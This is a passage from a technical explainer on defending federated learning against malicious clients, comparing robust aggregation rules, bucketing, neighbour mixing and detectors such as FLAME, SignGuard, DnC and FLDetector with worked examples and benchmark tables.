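In practice clients respond to the changing model, so the error doesn't grow forever, but training stops in the wrong place. Suppose the parameter starts at 0 and each client's update is the step to its own best value, which is 0.8 for one client, 2.4 for another and so on. With averaging, the parameter moves to 1.12 and stays there. With the median, it moves to 1.0. In the next round the clients send −0.2, −0.1 (three clients), 0 (two), 0.1 (three) and 1.4. The median of these is 0, so the parameter stays at 1.0 however long training continues,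 even though the dialect writer's phone sends 1.4 in every round.

Karimireddy and colleagues argue that for training to converge, the server has to choose honest clients about equally often as well as avoid malicious ones. They also designed an attack called mimic that exploits unequal selection by having every malicious client copy the update of one honest client. The copies are genuine updates, so the server can't filter them out, but they shift the majority toward that client. Under this attack, three of the four robust rules tested on non-IID digit data did clearly worse than plain averaging.

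### The loss that no method can avoid

A better rule could reduce all three losses, but some loss would remain. Suppose the server can't be sure that the quiet round is quiet. If the 2.4 comes from an honest client with rare data, the right answer is 1.12, the mean of all ten updates, but if it comes from an attacker, the right answer is 0.98, the mean of the other nine. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it must return the same result, which can't be right in both.

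| What the server does | Result | Error if the 2.4 is honest | Error if the 2.4 is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages everyone | 1.12 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Takes the median | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Flags and removes the client | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Picks the midpoint | 1.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The two right answers are 0.14 apart, so any result is at least 0.07 from one of them. This limit also applies to detectors. A detector that removes the client is exactly right in one case and has the largest error in the table in the other. The server can only do better with information beyond the updates, such as a clean dataset that includes the dialect, or good reason to think that nobody is attacking. This is why some servers check for an attack before switching on their defence.

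In general, let the odd clients make up a share $\delta$ of the total and lie at a distance $D$ from the rest. Including them moves the mean by $\delta D$, so the unavoidable error is $\delta D / 2$. In the example, $\delta$ is 0.1 and $D$ is 1.42.

This can also be written in terms of how much honest clients differ. If all the clients are honest, and the ordinary ones agree with one another, the variance of the updates is $\zeta^2 = \delta(1-\delta)D^2$. Substituting for $D$ gives

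$$\left(\frac{\delta D}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{4}$$

So the squared error grows with the share of clients that might be malicious, multiplied by the variance among honest ones.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the same product limits a whole training run. Their theorem concerns any training algorithm whatsoever, and assumes that up to a share $\delta$ of the clients are malicious. It also assumes that the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean is at most $\zeta^2$. Then there are honest clients for which the final model $w$ satisfies

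$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f(w) \rVert^2 \ge c\,\delta\,\zeta^2$$

Here $f$ is the average error over honest clients, $\nabla f$ is its gradient, which is zero at the best model, and $c$ is a positive constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The bound holds however long training lasts. It holds even for easy problems, since the clients in the theorem have smooth, strongly convex (bowl-shaped) error functions.

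This worst-case result shows that some collections of clients cause this much error, but a given collection may cause much less. Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that a suitable rule combined with momentum keeps the error to the same order, so only the constant could be improved.

*Fixing by Mixing* restates the theorem for smooth error functions that need not be bowl-shaped, and adds a single-round version that gives the exact constant. The single-round version concerns how small a rule's robustness coefficient can be. A rule has robustness coefficient $\kappa$ if its squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates, whichever $K - f$ of the $K$ clients are honest.

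Suppose eight of ten clients send 0, two send 1, and $f = 2$. If the eight are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so the rule must return 0. But the honest clients might be the two that sent 1 and six of those that sent 0. Their mean is then 0.25 and their variance is 0.1875. The inputs are the same, so the rule still returns 0, and its squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance. Therefore, no rule can have a coefficient below 1/3 here, and the general limit is $f/(K-2f)$.

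The table compares that limit with the coefficients that *Fixing by Mixing* proves for common rules, worked out for ten clients.

| | One attacker | Two attackers | Four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | 0.13 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 2.67 | 36 |
| Median and geometric median | 5.06 | 7.11 | 36 |
| Krum (slight variant) | 6.75 | 8 | 18 |

These coefficients give upper bounds on the error, and real errors are usually smaller. How the coefficients change with the number of attackers matters more than their values. As the number of attackers falls, the trimmed mean's coefficient approaches zero if the server trims correspondingly less. The coefficients of the median, the geometric median and Krum never fall below 4 or 6, and this is not only a weakness of the proof. If honest clients are split evenly between −1 and +1, a single attacker can move the output of all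 three rules to +1, although the honest mean is 0. A server that uses one of these rules gives up accuracy for protection against a large attack, even when the threat is tiny.

### Accuracy measured with every client honest

Karimireddy and colleagues measured accuracy without an attack by training a digit classifier with 20 clients, all honest. They made the data imbalanced by giving each digit only a fraction as many examples as the one before it. The last two columns of the table show the same tests with bucketing, a remedy explained below.

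| Rule | IID | Non-IID | IID, with bucketing | Non-IID, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 98.4% | 93.3% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

On non-IID data without bucketing, Krum, the median and the geometric median lost between 9 and 18 points of accuracy with no attackers. Krum's accuracy varied by nearly 5 points either way between runs, so its lead over the other two may not mean much.

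Overall accuracy understates these losses. Karimireddy and colleagues explain that accuracy below 90% corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits and ignoring the rest. That only makes sense if the test data was also imbalanced, since a model that knew three digits out of ten would score about 30% on a balanced test. Clients with rare digits therefore ended up with a model that couldn't read them, even though its reported accuracy was 80%.

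Centred clipping lost no accuracy, but its radius was 10 divided by one minus the momentum setting, which is 100 at the common setting of 0.9. If no honest update lies that far from the previous result, the server is just averaging. The test shows that the rule does no harm when it clips nothing, but doesn't measure how well it works when clipping is needed.

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers far more methods but gives no-attack accuracy only as an average over all of them. When clients took one training step per round, the average on handwritten digits was 96.9% with IID data and 93.7% with non-IID data. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 74.7% to 63.0%. Some of these drops would have happened with plain averaging, because non-IID data makes training harder under any aggregation method.

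Their appendix and main tables do allow a rough comparison rule by rule. They report accuracy on ordinary inputs while malicious clients poison their own training data, mostly to plant backdoors. Backdoor attackers try to preserve that accuracy, so these figures should be close to those without an attack. The table gives the figures for handwritten digits with one training step per round, averaged over seven attacks.

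| Rule | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| Norm clipping | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Geometric median | 95.3% | 93.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 94.8% | 93.2% |
| Centred clipping | 95.1% | 91.0% |
| FLTrust | 97.4% | 89.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 96.4% | 81.6% |
| Krum | 94.5% | 75.7% |
| Median | 95.4% | 74.9% |

The median and Krum lose the most accuracy when moving from IID to non-IID data, around 19 or 20 points, and Multi-Krum loses 15. In the earlier experiment, Krum lost only about half as much as the median. The geometric median does much better here than in the earlier experiment, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues used balanced data and a milder split between clients.

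The comparison does not work on CIFAR-10. With non-IID data, plain averaging reached only 55.0% accuracy and the median 69.5%, so the attacks must have lowered ordinary accuracy as well.

Zhang and colleagues mention in passing that some methods filter non-IID updates so strictly that training converges slowly and needs a lower learning rate. An operator may therefore notice the extra training rounds before noticing lower accuracy.

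### Bucketing

Bucketing addresses both the bias and its repetition across rounds. In every round, the server shuffles the clients at random, splits them into small groups, averages the updates within each group, and applies a robust rule to the group averages. The averages vary less than the original updates, and the shuffling gives an unusual client different partners each time.

Bucketing works well on the 21 clients that sent −1 and +1. Grouping them in twos gives ten pairs and one client left over. Some pairs average −1, some average +1, and about half are mixed and average 0. If even one pair is mixed, the median of the eleven group averages is 0, which is close to the true mean of −0.05. Without bucketing, the median was −1.

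Bucketing helps the dialect writer much less. Whichever client the 2.4 is paired with in the quiet round, their average is still the highest of the five, so the median always falls between 0.95 and 1.05. Bucketing helps less when one client differs from all the others than when many clients differ from one another.

Larger buckets would help that client as well. With two buckets of five, the median of the two averages is again 1.12, but a single attacker can move it anywhere. A malicious client can corrupt its whole bucket's average, so with ten clients in pairs the median tolerates two attackers instead of four. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that Krum, the median and the geometric median meet their definition of robustness if the server sets the bucket size to the largest malicious share the rule can tolerate, divided by the share the server expects. A server that expects almost no attackers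 would put all clients in one bucket, which is plain averaging.

With buckets of two in the experiment above, they recovered about 15 of the points that the median and the geometric median had lost on non-IID data, and 3 of the 9 that Krum had lost, with negligible extra computation. But in the backdoor comparison by Zhang and colleagues, bucketing followed by Krum reached only 45% on IID data, far below Krum alone. Spoiled buckets are a likely reason, since Krum tolerates fewer attackers than the median.

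### Mixing each update with its neighbours

*Fixing by Mixing* criticizes bucketing because an unlucky shuffle can put attackers in too many buckets. It proposes a deterministic alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the average of its $K - f$ nearest neighbours, including the update itself, and then applies a robust rule to the mixed updates.

With 21 clients and $f = 4$, each update of −1 is averaged with the ten other −1 updates and six +1 updates, which gives −0.29. The median of the mixed updates is also −0.29, which is still too low but much closer to −0.05 than −1 was.

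In the quiet round, mixing makes the result slightly worse. With $f = 1$, the mixed update for each of the nine ordinary clients leaves out the 2.4, because it is the farthest away, so all nine mixed updates equal 0.98. The median is then 0.98, the same as if a detector had removed the client.

The evidence for mixing comes from runs with attackers. The most relevant runs use the mimic attack, where every update the server receives is one an honest client might have sent. Four of the 17 clients were malicious, and the digit data was extremely non-IID. Plain averaging without attackers reached 98.0% accuracy. The figures are the best accuracy reached during each run.

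| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 86.8% | 94.9% | 97.7% |
| Median | 64.0% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 89.8% | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| Geometric median | 96.9% | 97.7% | 97.2% |

Mixing brought every rule to within about 2 points of plain averaging, which is a strong result for data this uneven. The proof is less encouraging for small groups. If a rule has coefficient $\kappa$, adding mixing gives it a coefficient of at most

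$$\frac{8f}{K-f}(\kappa + 1)$$

Mixing lowers Krum's error bound from about 6.1 to 0.57 with one attacker among 100 clients, but raises it from 8 to 18 with two among ten. The bound improves only when fewer than about a tenth of the clients are attackers. Mixing still improved results in experiments with more than twice that share, so the proof is probably too pessimistic. Mixing also takes about as much computation as Krum.

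### Learning how much each client should count

Bucketing and mixing change the updates before aggregation. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how the server weights the remaining clients after it removes suspected malicious ones. The server normally weights them equally, but removing clients can leave some labels scarce, and equal weights don't correct that.

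They let the server learn the weights along with the model, by solving

$$\min_{w,\,p}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k F_k(w)$$

where $F_k(w)$ is the model's error on client $k$'s data and $p_k$ is that client's weight. The weights can't be negative, they add up to 1, at most $s$ of them can be above zero, and none can exceed a cap $t$. If the cap is exactly $1/s$, the only possibility is to drop the rest and weight $s$ clients equally, which is the usual method. A higher cap gives the server some freedom.

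Each round takes two exchanges. The clients first send their gradients, and the server tries a step with the current weights. The clients then report the error and gradient they get from the trial model. The server adjusts each weight accordingly, keeps the $s$ largest, and takes the real step. Parsa and colleagues designed this for groups of hospitals or banks that take part in every round. They argue that faster convergence can make up for the second exchange.

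This may not help clients with rare data, because the server lowers a client's weight when it reports a high error, and the model does badly on rare data. In the example, with the parameter at 1.0 and half the squared distance as the error, the dialect writer's phone would report 0.98, and no other client would report more than 0.02. The cap stops the server from putting all the weight on a few easy clients, but it doesn't protect the dialect writer's phone. The method looks better suited to rebalancing groups of ordinary clients.

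Parsa and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than other robust methods under five attacks on two datasets, with the largest gains when the data was highly non-IID and many clients were malicious. In one test with 40% of clients malicious, the honest clients' weights soon stabilized at positive values. The accuracy gains reflect both better weights and the suppression of attackers, so an operator can't use them to estimate how much accuracy the method recovers when there is no attack.

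A simpler version of the same idea reduces a suspicious client's weight instead of excluding it. The detector by Younesi and colleagues weights clients by a reputation score and excludes only those with the lowest scores. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of clients malicious, removing this gradual weighting lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 83.5%, the largest drop from removing any one component. Because so few clients were malicious, much of that drop may come from a hard cut-off excluding honest clients.

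### When clients have similar data

Robust aggregation loses much less accuracy when clients hold similar data. Without the dialect writer, the other nine clients in the quiet round have a mean of 0.98 and a median of 1.0. In the IID column of the table from Karimireddy and colleagues, no rule lost more than about 1 point, and the geometric median lost 0.2. In the IID results from Zhang and colleagues, every rule in the table was within a point of plain averaging or above it. The unavoidable error in the lower bounds also disappears when honest clients have identical data, because $\zeta^2$ is then zero.

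This gives a company that shuffles its own data across its own machines good reason not to worry much about losing accuracy to a robust rule. We can conclude little from it about phones or hospitals, where the data isn't shuffled this way.

Karimireddy and colleagues show that, even when clients' data differs, the lower bound no longer applies if one model can fit every honest client at once. The single parameter in the example can't do this, because it has to be either 1.0 or 2.4. But a large model can learn both the dialect and the standard language. As it does so, every honest client's gradient shrinks towards zero, their updates become more alike, and an attacker finds it harder to hide among them.

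They replace the fixed limit $\zeta^2$ with one that shrinks during training. The average squared distance between honest gradients and their mean can be at most $B^2$ times the mean's squared length. Training then converges to a point where the gradient is zero if $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ measures the quality of the aggregation rule. With 10% of clients malicious ($\delta = 0.1$) and $c = 1$, $B$ must be below about 0.41, which is hard to satisfy when clients have very different data.

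The proof also needs an aggregation rule that becomes more accurate as honest clients' updates become more similar. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this for the median and Krum only with bucketing. Their digit experiment suggests that the condition matters. The model could learn all ten digits, since it reached 98.8% accuracy with plain averaging, but it lost 18 points with the median alone and 3 points with the median and buckets of two.

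## Detecting malicious clients from the updates they send

Robust rules lose accuracy because they treat the dialect writer's 2.4 much like an attacker's −5. A detector should remove the −5s and keep the 2.4. To tell them apart, the server can compare each update with the others in the same round, with what clean data would produce, or with the same client's past updates.

The table applies seven methods to the example's ten clients, of whom eight are honest and two send −5.

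| Method | Signal | What the server must hold | Clients flagged in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Angle between updates | This round's updates | Both attackers |
| SignGuard | Length of the update, and its shares of positive, zero and negative entries | This round's updates | Both attackers, and the 2.4 if the length limit is strict |
| DnC | Distance along the direction in which updates differ most | This round's updates and a guess at the number of attackers | Both attackers, if the guess is two |
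| Autoencoder | Error when a trained network compresses and rebuilds the update | A clean dataset and the trained network | Depends on the clean data |
| SafeFL | Error of the client's model on synthetic data | 25 to 30 past shared models | Depends on the synthetic data |
| Loss trend | Change in the training error the client reports | Each client's last reported error and a counter | Neither attacker, if they report believable errors |
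| FLDetector | Gap between the predicted update and the real one | Each client's last update and ten rounds of history | Both attackers |

### Comparing the updates of one round

Auror, the early detector that Li and colleagues credited, sorts updates with k-means, which splits points into a fixed number of groups so that each point is close to its group's average. Auror uses two groups, and the server treats the smaller one as malicious. In the quiet round, where all ten clients are honest, k-means puts the 2.4 in a group alone, so the server discards the dialect writer's update.

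*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) points out that sorting updates into a fixed number of groups can exclude many honest clients when nobody is attacking. Attackers can also exploit the fixed number. If one attacker sends −5 and the other sends −500, k-means isolates the −500 and leaves the −5 among the honest updates, and the mean of that group is 0.47.

In FLAME, the server computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates. This is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 for updates that point the same way and 2 for opposite ones. An attacker can't change it by scaling an update up or down. The server then runs HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves other points unassigned. FLAME sets the minimum group size at just over half the clients, so only one group can form, and the server discards the updates outside it.

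In the example, the eight honest updates are all positive, so they lie at distance 0 from each other and distance 2 from the attackers. The server keeps all eight, including the 2.4, because the distance depends on the angle between updates and not on their length. The example makes the method look better than it would with a large model, because updates to a single parameter can point in only two directions. In a large model, honest clients with different data can send updates that point in many directions.

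FLAME then clips the remaining updates to the median length of all ten, which is 1.05, and the mean becomes 0.97. Clipping therefore still suppresses the dialect writer's contribution. In the quiet round the server removes nobody, but clipping to the median length of 1.0 gives a result of 0.95, well below the correct 1.12. Finally, the server adds random noise in proportion to the clipping limit to weaken any remaining backdoor.

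Nguyen and colleagues include the noise in FLAME because they don't expect to catch every attacker. An attacker can train a backdoored model so that both its angle and its length look normal, so the clients FLAME removes are an incomplete list of suspects. Nguyen and colleagues also designed a cryptographic version that keeps individual updates private, which partly answers the objection that detection and secure aggregation are incompatible.

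The attack A Little Is Enough shows how an attacker can look normal. For each parameter, the malicious clients send

$$\mu - z\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values, and $z$ depends on the number of clients. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, $z$ is about 0.29. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, prove for IID data that if $z$ is small enough, the malicious update can be closer to the average update than some honest updates are. This holds for both distance and angle.

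A server that flags updates far from the mean can flag honest clients before malicious ones. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters and honest values vary independently from one parameter to the next. Small differences add up over all the parameters, so an honest update typically lies about 100 standard deviations ($\sqrt{10{,}000}$) from the mean. In this example, a malicious update lies only 29 standard deviations away.

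SignGuard, the method of Xu and colleagues, instead uses the signs of the entries in each update. The standard deviation of the honest values for a parameter is often larger than their mean, so a small shift can turn a positive value negative. If the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the attackers send −0.045. If every parameter were like this, about 58% of the entries in an honest update would be positive, and none in a malicious one.

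The server computes the shares of positive, zero and negative entries in each update, groups the updates by these shares, and trusts the largest group. It also compares each update's length with the median length, with a strict upper limit and a loose lower one. Only updates that pass both checks go into the average. In the example, the dialect writer's 2.4 is 2.3 times the median length and the −5s are 4.8 times the median, so the operator's upper limit determines whether the dialect writer's update is kept. The shares are also less informative in networks such as ResNet-18, where honest updates have about as many positive entries as negative ones.

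In designing SignGuard, Xu and colleagues assume that updates arrive anonymously, so the server can't trace a client from one round to the next. SignGuard can therefore run where a detector that collects evidence about each client over several rounds could not. But the operator learns only that some update looked bad, so they can filter it out of the round but can't investigate the client that sent it.

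DnC (divide-and-conquer) uses the fact that colluding attackers usually push their updates in the same direction. In the model with 10,000 parameters, all 20 malicious updates are shifted by 29 standard deviations along one shared direction, while an honest update typically varies by only one. The server has to find that direction.

1. It picks a random subset of the parameters, to save computation, and subtracts the mean update.
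2. It finds the direction $v$ along which the remaining differences vary most (the top singular vector).
3. It gives each client the score $(\langle u_k - \mu, v\rangle)^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean update. This is the client's squared distance from the mean along $v$.
4. It removes a set number of clients with the highest scores, based on its guess at the number of attackers, and averages the rest.

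The server can repeat this with other subsets and keep only the clients that are never removed. The method has a guarantee if the squared distance between the means of the malicious and benign updates is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance in any direction and $\varepsilon$ is the malicious share of clients. With 20% of clients malicious, the means must be at least about 5.5 standard deviations apart.

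In the example, the two clients that sent −5 each score 24.2, the client that sent 2.4 scores 6.2, and no other client scores above 1.4. A server that expects two attackers removes the two clients that sent −5 and gets exactly 1.15. In the quiet round, the same server removes the clients that sent 2.4 and 0.8 and gets 1.0, because it removes two clients whether or not anyone is attacking.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues tested DnC with 20% of clients malicious in *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (2023). On CIFAR-10 with IID data, its accuracy was 64% without an attack and never fell below 46% under one. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, its accuracy was 82% without an attack and 7% under the worst one, Min-Sum. The attackers knew every honest update and kept their own close enough to the others to pass as ordinary. When they did not know the honest updates,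 accuracy under Min-Sum was 71%. Different writers' updates already point in different directions, so the direction of greatest variation, which DnC uses to find malicious updates, may have nothing to do with the attack.

### Comparing updates with clean data

In Li and colleagues' detector, the server trains a model on its clean data and records the updates that training produces. It then uses those updates to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and approximately reconstructs the input from them. If the autoencoder reconstructs a client's update with a large error, the server flags the client.

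Suppose updates from the clean data have two entries that are always equal, such as (0.8, 0.8) or (1.1, 1.1). An autoencoder trained on these updates can store the average of the two entries and output it twice. It reconstructs an attacker's update of (1, −1) as (0, 0), with an error of 1.41. But if an honest client with rare data sends (2.4, 0.4), the autoencoder reconstructs it as (1.4, 1.4), and the error is also 1.41. The server can therefore mistake an honest client for an attacker if the clean dataset lacks that client's kind of data.

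Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, compared the autoencoder with their own method when 28% of clients were malicious. They gave the autoencoder a generous advantage by making the server's clean data identical to all the clients' data combined, but its results were still erratic. On handwritten digits, with any of three robust rules, it identified every client correctly under the A Little Is Enough attack. Under an untargeted attack with plain averaging, it missed 99% of the attackers on FEMNIST and flagged every client on CIFAR-10. Poor clean data is unlikely to explain the CIFAR-10 failure, which may reflect the difficulty of setting a cut-off for the error.

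SafeFL, the detector proposed by Dou and colleagues, replaces the clean dataset with an artificial one. In each of the first 25 to 30 rounds, the server groups the clients' models with k-means, averages the models in the largest group and stores the resulting shared model. It then generates 100 training examples and adjusts them until training a stored model on them for 15 steps produces a model close to the one stored 15 rounds later. From then on, the server measures each client's model on these examples and treats a high error as a sign that the client may be malicious.

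The examples SafeFL uses to test client models don't need to resemble any client's data, as long as malicious models do worse on them than honest ones. This makes SafeFL easier to deploy than a detector that needs real data. But the server builds the examples from early training rounds that it filtered with k-means, so an attack that gets past the filter also affects the examples.

One version of SafeFL flags every client whose error is above the median, and the other groups the errors and trusts the largest group. Dou and colleagues admit that the median version flags half the clients in every round. But they also report that it classified 92% to 99% of clients correctly when all were honest, and a rule that flags half of them can't exceed 50%. This inconsistency is a reason for some caution about their other numbers.

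### The trend of a client's loss

A client's loss is its model's error on its own training data, and it normally falls as training goes on. The detector that Bhaskar and colleagues proposed in January 2026 uses this single number. Each client reports its loss $\ell_k^t$ in round $t$, and the server computes the relative change

$$\Delta_k^t = \frac{|\ell_k^t - \ell_k^{t-1}|}{\ell_k^{t-1} + \epsilon}$$

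where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The server flags a client if the change exceeds an upper threshold. It also flags one if the change is below a lower threshold while the loss is still high, which may mean that the client isn't really training. A flag sets the client's counter to a fixed number, which drops by one in each round without a new flag, and the reduced weight lasts until it reaches zero.

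Flagging clients by their reported loss takes very little compute, and the server doesn't have to inspect any updates. But each client reports its own loss, so the attackers in the example can send −5 and report a loss that falls smoothly, and the server will never flag them. Honest clients may also look suspicious. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance from a client's best value, and an attack moves the parameter from 0 to −1. A client whose best value is 1.0 then truthfully reports that its loss has risen from 0.5 to 2.0, an increase of 300%.

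The only test had five clients, one of them malicious, and ran for 20 rounds on handwritten digits with non-IID data. Accuracy was 84% with the detector and 41% with plain averaging. The attacker manipulated the loss it reported, but plain averaging doesn't use that number, and Bhaskar and colleagues don't explain how the manipulation lowered accuracy so much. They also don't report how often the detector missed attackers or wrongly flagged clients. The idea is worth testing further, but this experiment doesn't show that it detects attackers who lie convincingly.

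### FLDetector step by step

FLDetector can predict an honest client's update because the client has the same data in every round. The update changes only because the shared model has changed, and the server knows exactly how the model changed.

Suppose each client takes one gradient step on all its data, so that its update $u_k^t$ points in the direction in which its error falls fastest. Then

$$u_k^t = u_k^{t-1} - H_k^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

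Here $w_t$ is the shared model in round $t$. The Hessian $H_k^t$ is a table that records how the client's gradient changes as each parameter moves, averaged along the path between the two models. The relation is exact, and it is the reason honest behaviour leaves a trace that an attacker who invents updates will probably not reproduce. (Zhang, Cao and colleagues write it with gradients, so their sign is a plus.)

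The server can't compute $H_k^t$ because it has no access to the client's data. For a model with 1,663,370 parameters, the table would also have about 2.8 trillion entries. Instead, the server uses L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the effect of the Hessian from a few recent steps. It uses the changes in the shared model and the combined update over the last ten rounds to make one estimate, $\hat{H}^t$, for all clients. Each round then goes as follows.

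1. The server predicts each client's update as $\hat{u}_k^t = u_k^{t-1} - \hat{H}^t(w_t - w_{t-1})$.
2. It measures the distance between the prediction and the update the client really sent, and divides it by the total distance over all clients.
3. It averages this share over the last ten rounds, which gives the client's suspicion score.
4. It tests whether the scores form more than one group. To do this it runs k-means with one to ten groups and compares how tightly the scores cluster with how tightly random, evenly scattered numbers cluster (the gap statistic).
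5. If there is more than one group, it splits the clients into two groups and flags the one with the higher average score.
6. It removes the flagged clients for good and restarts training with the others.

In the example, let each honest client's update again be the step from the current parameter to its own best value. The parameter starts at 0, and the server moves it to 0.95, the median of the ten updates. Every honest client's next update is then 0.95 lower than its last, so the dialect writer sends 1.45 instead of 2.4. If the server has the right curvature, which is 1 here, it predicts all eight honest updates exactly. It predicts −5.95 for each of the two attackers, but they send −5 again, so only their updates differ from the predictions.

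FLDetector handles the dialect writer better than any method that looks only at one round, because the writer's updates are far from other clients' updates but change between rounds as the server predicts.

The parameter in the example stays at 0.95 from then on, so the attackers' constant −5 also becomes perfectly predictable. This weakness means the server has to catch such attackers while the model is still changing.

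Plain averaging makes the prediction worse. The average of all ten updates is −0.08, so the parameter moves to −0.08, and the next average is −0.016. The server therefore estimates a curvature of 0.8 instead of 1, because the two attackers sent the same update after the model changed. Honest clients now have small gaps between their predicted and actual updates. Each honest client's share of the total gap rises from 0% to about 6%, and each attacker's share falls from 50% to 25%.

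Zhang, Cao and colleagues prove that an honest client's expected score is lower than a malicious client's, under narrow conditions. The clients' data must be IID, the server must use plain averaging, and the learning rate (the size of each step) must be small. The attackers must all use the same simple attack, reversing their true update in every round. As written, the proof also assumes that the attacker's previous update was honest, so strictly it covers only the round in which the reversal begins. The theorem compares expected scores and does not establish how many clients the server will misjudge.

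With 100 clients and the digit-reading network, the stored updates and history take about 0.8 gigabytes, which is no obstacle for a server.

### What the 2022 tests found

Zhang, Cao and colleagues made 28% of clients malicious, had every client take part in every round, and started detection in round 50 because earlier rounds were unstable. They used 100 clients for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and 300 for FEMNIST. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they gave half of the examples with a given label to one group of clients and spread the rest over the others.

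One attack was untargeted, and the other three planted backdoors. In the scaling attack, each attacker multiplies its backdoored update by 100. In the distributed attack, four groups of attackers each plant a quarter of the trigger. The backdoor version of A Little Is Enough trims the attackers' updates to a normal range. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 when the server aggregated with the median.

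| Attack | Accuracy without FLDetector | Accuracy with it | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Honest clients flagged | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 27.8% | 65.9% | – | – | 0% | 0% |
| Scaling | 66.6% | 65.7% | 91.2% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Distributed backdoor | 66.1% | 65.2% | 93.5% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
| A Little Is Enough | 62.1% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 1.8% | 15% | 7% |

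Accuracy without an attack was 65.8%, so detection restored essentially all the accuracy lost to the untargeted attack. But that baseline used median aggregation on only the 72 honest clients, so it doesn't account for any accuracy lost by using the median instead of plain averaging. On MNIST, where Zhang, Cao and colleagues report both, accuracy without an attack was 98.4% with plain averaging and 97.6% with the median.

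On FEMNIST, FLDetector missed no attackers under any attack or aggregation rule. With plain averaging it wrongly flagged up to 20% of honest clients, about 43 of 216, but with the median it flagged none. Zhang, Cao and colleagues suggest that a robust rule gives a better estimate of the Hessian, which agrees with the example above. The count of 216 honest clients is based on the 84 malicious clients described in the setup. The number of malicious clients is given as 28 in a table caption, but the reported accuracies fit 84.

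Detection did not remove the need for robust aggregation. On MNIST with plain averaging, FLDetector missed about three of the 28 attackers under the scaling and distributed attacks. After the server removed the other attackers and restarted training, those it missed still achieved attack success rates of 99.6% and 99.5%. With median aggregation, the rates were 0.5% and 0.4%, though the median alone already kept them at 0.5%. With plain averaging, a detector needs to find every backdoor attacker, while a robust rule makes a few misses harmless.

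Zhang, Cao and colleagues also tested simpler versions of their method to check what the prediction contributes. One scored clients by the length of their updates. On FEMNIST, with the median and the untargeted attack, it flagged 82% of honest clients and missed every attacker, presumably because the attackers' updates were shorter than the honest ones. Another ignored the change in the model and predicted that each client would repeat its last update. In the same setting, it flagged 28% of honest clients and missed 54% of attackers, while the full method made no mistakes. Under the scaling and distributed attacks on CIFAR-10, this second version did nearly as well as the full method, so the Hessian matters more for some attacks than for others.

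Detection became less accurate as the data became more non-IID and as the number of attackers grew. Accuracy began to fall at about 30 malicious clients in 100 for the untargeted attack and about 20 in 100 for the A Little Is Enough attack.

The FLDetector paper also tested an attacker who knows about the defense and keeps its update close to the one the server will predict. This made detection less accurate, but the backdoor still mostly failed because the constrained updates had little effect. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only the scaling attack on CIFAR-10 with median aggregation. That attack relies on large updates, so limiting their size weakens it. An attack that uses small, steady shifts from the start may lose less of its effect.

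### Later tests of FLDetector

Rival teams ran the later tests, which is a reason for caution, but those tests covered conditions that the 2022 tests did not.

Yan and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final model on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. The table gives FLDetector's results under two untargeted attacks. In the optimisation attack, attackers search for an update that moves the combined result as far as possible from its correct value. In Min-Max, they keep their update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The first column gives the share of each label's examples that went to one group of clients.

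| Data | Optimisation attack | Min-Max attack |
|---|---|---|
| IID | 64% | 52% |
| 50% | 60% | 55% |
| 80% | 35% | 2% |

Plain averaging without an attack reached 66% accuracy on the IID data. The 2% is probably a misprint, since guessing among ten classes would give 10%. The 35% is also poor, and the drop from the second row to the third fits what Zhang, Cao and colleagues had found about non-IID data.

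Yan and colleagues propose a more active check, RECESS. The server shortens a client's last update, turns it slightly, and returns it to that client as if it were the new combined update. An honest client, however unusual its data, keeps moving towards its own best model, so its reply should be stable. An attacker who optimises against the other updates tends to change direction sharply. The server lowers a client's trust score after each suspicious reply.

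With 80% of each label's examples in one group, RECESS kept accuracy at 60% and 58% under the two attacks. The server has to use some training rounds for testing and send each client a separate message. Like FLDetector, RECESS needed a robust aggregation rule against backdoors. The scaling attack succeeded on every targeted input when the server used weighted averaging, and on none when it used the median.

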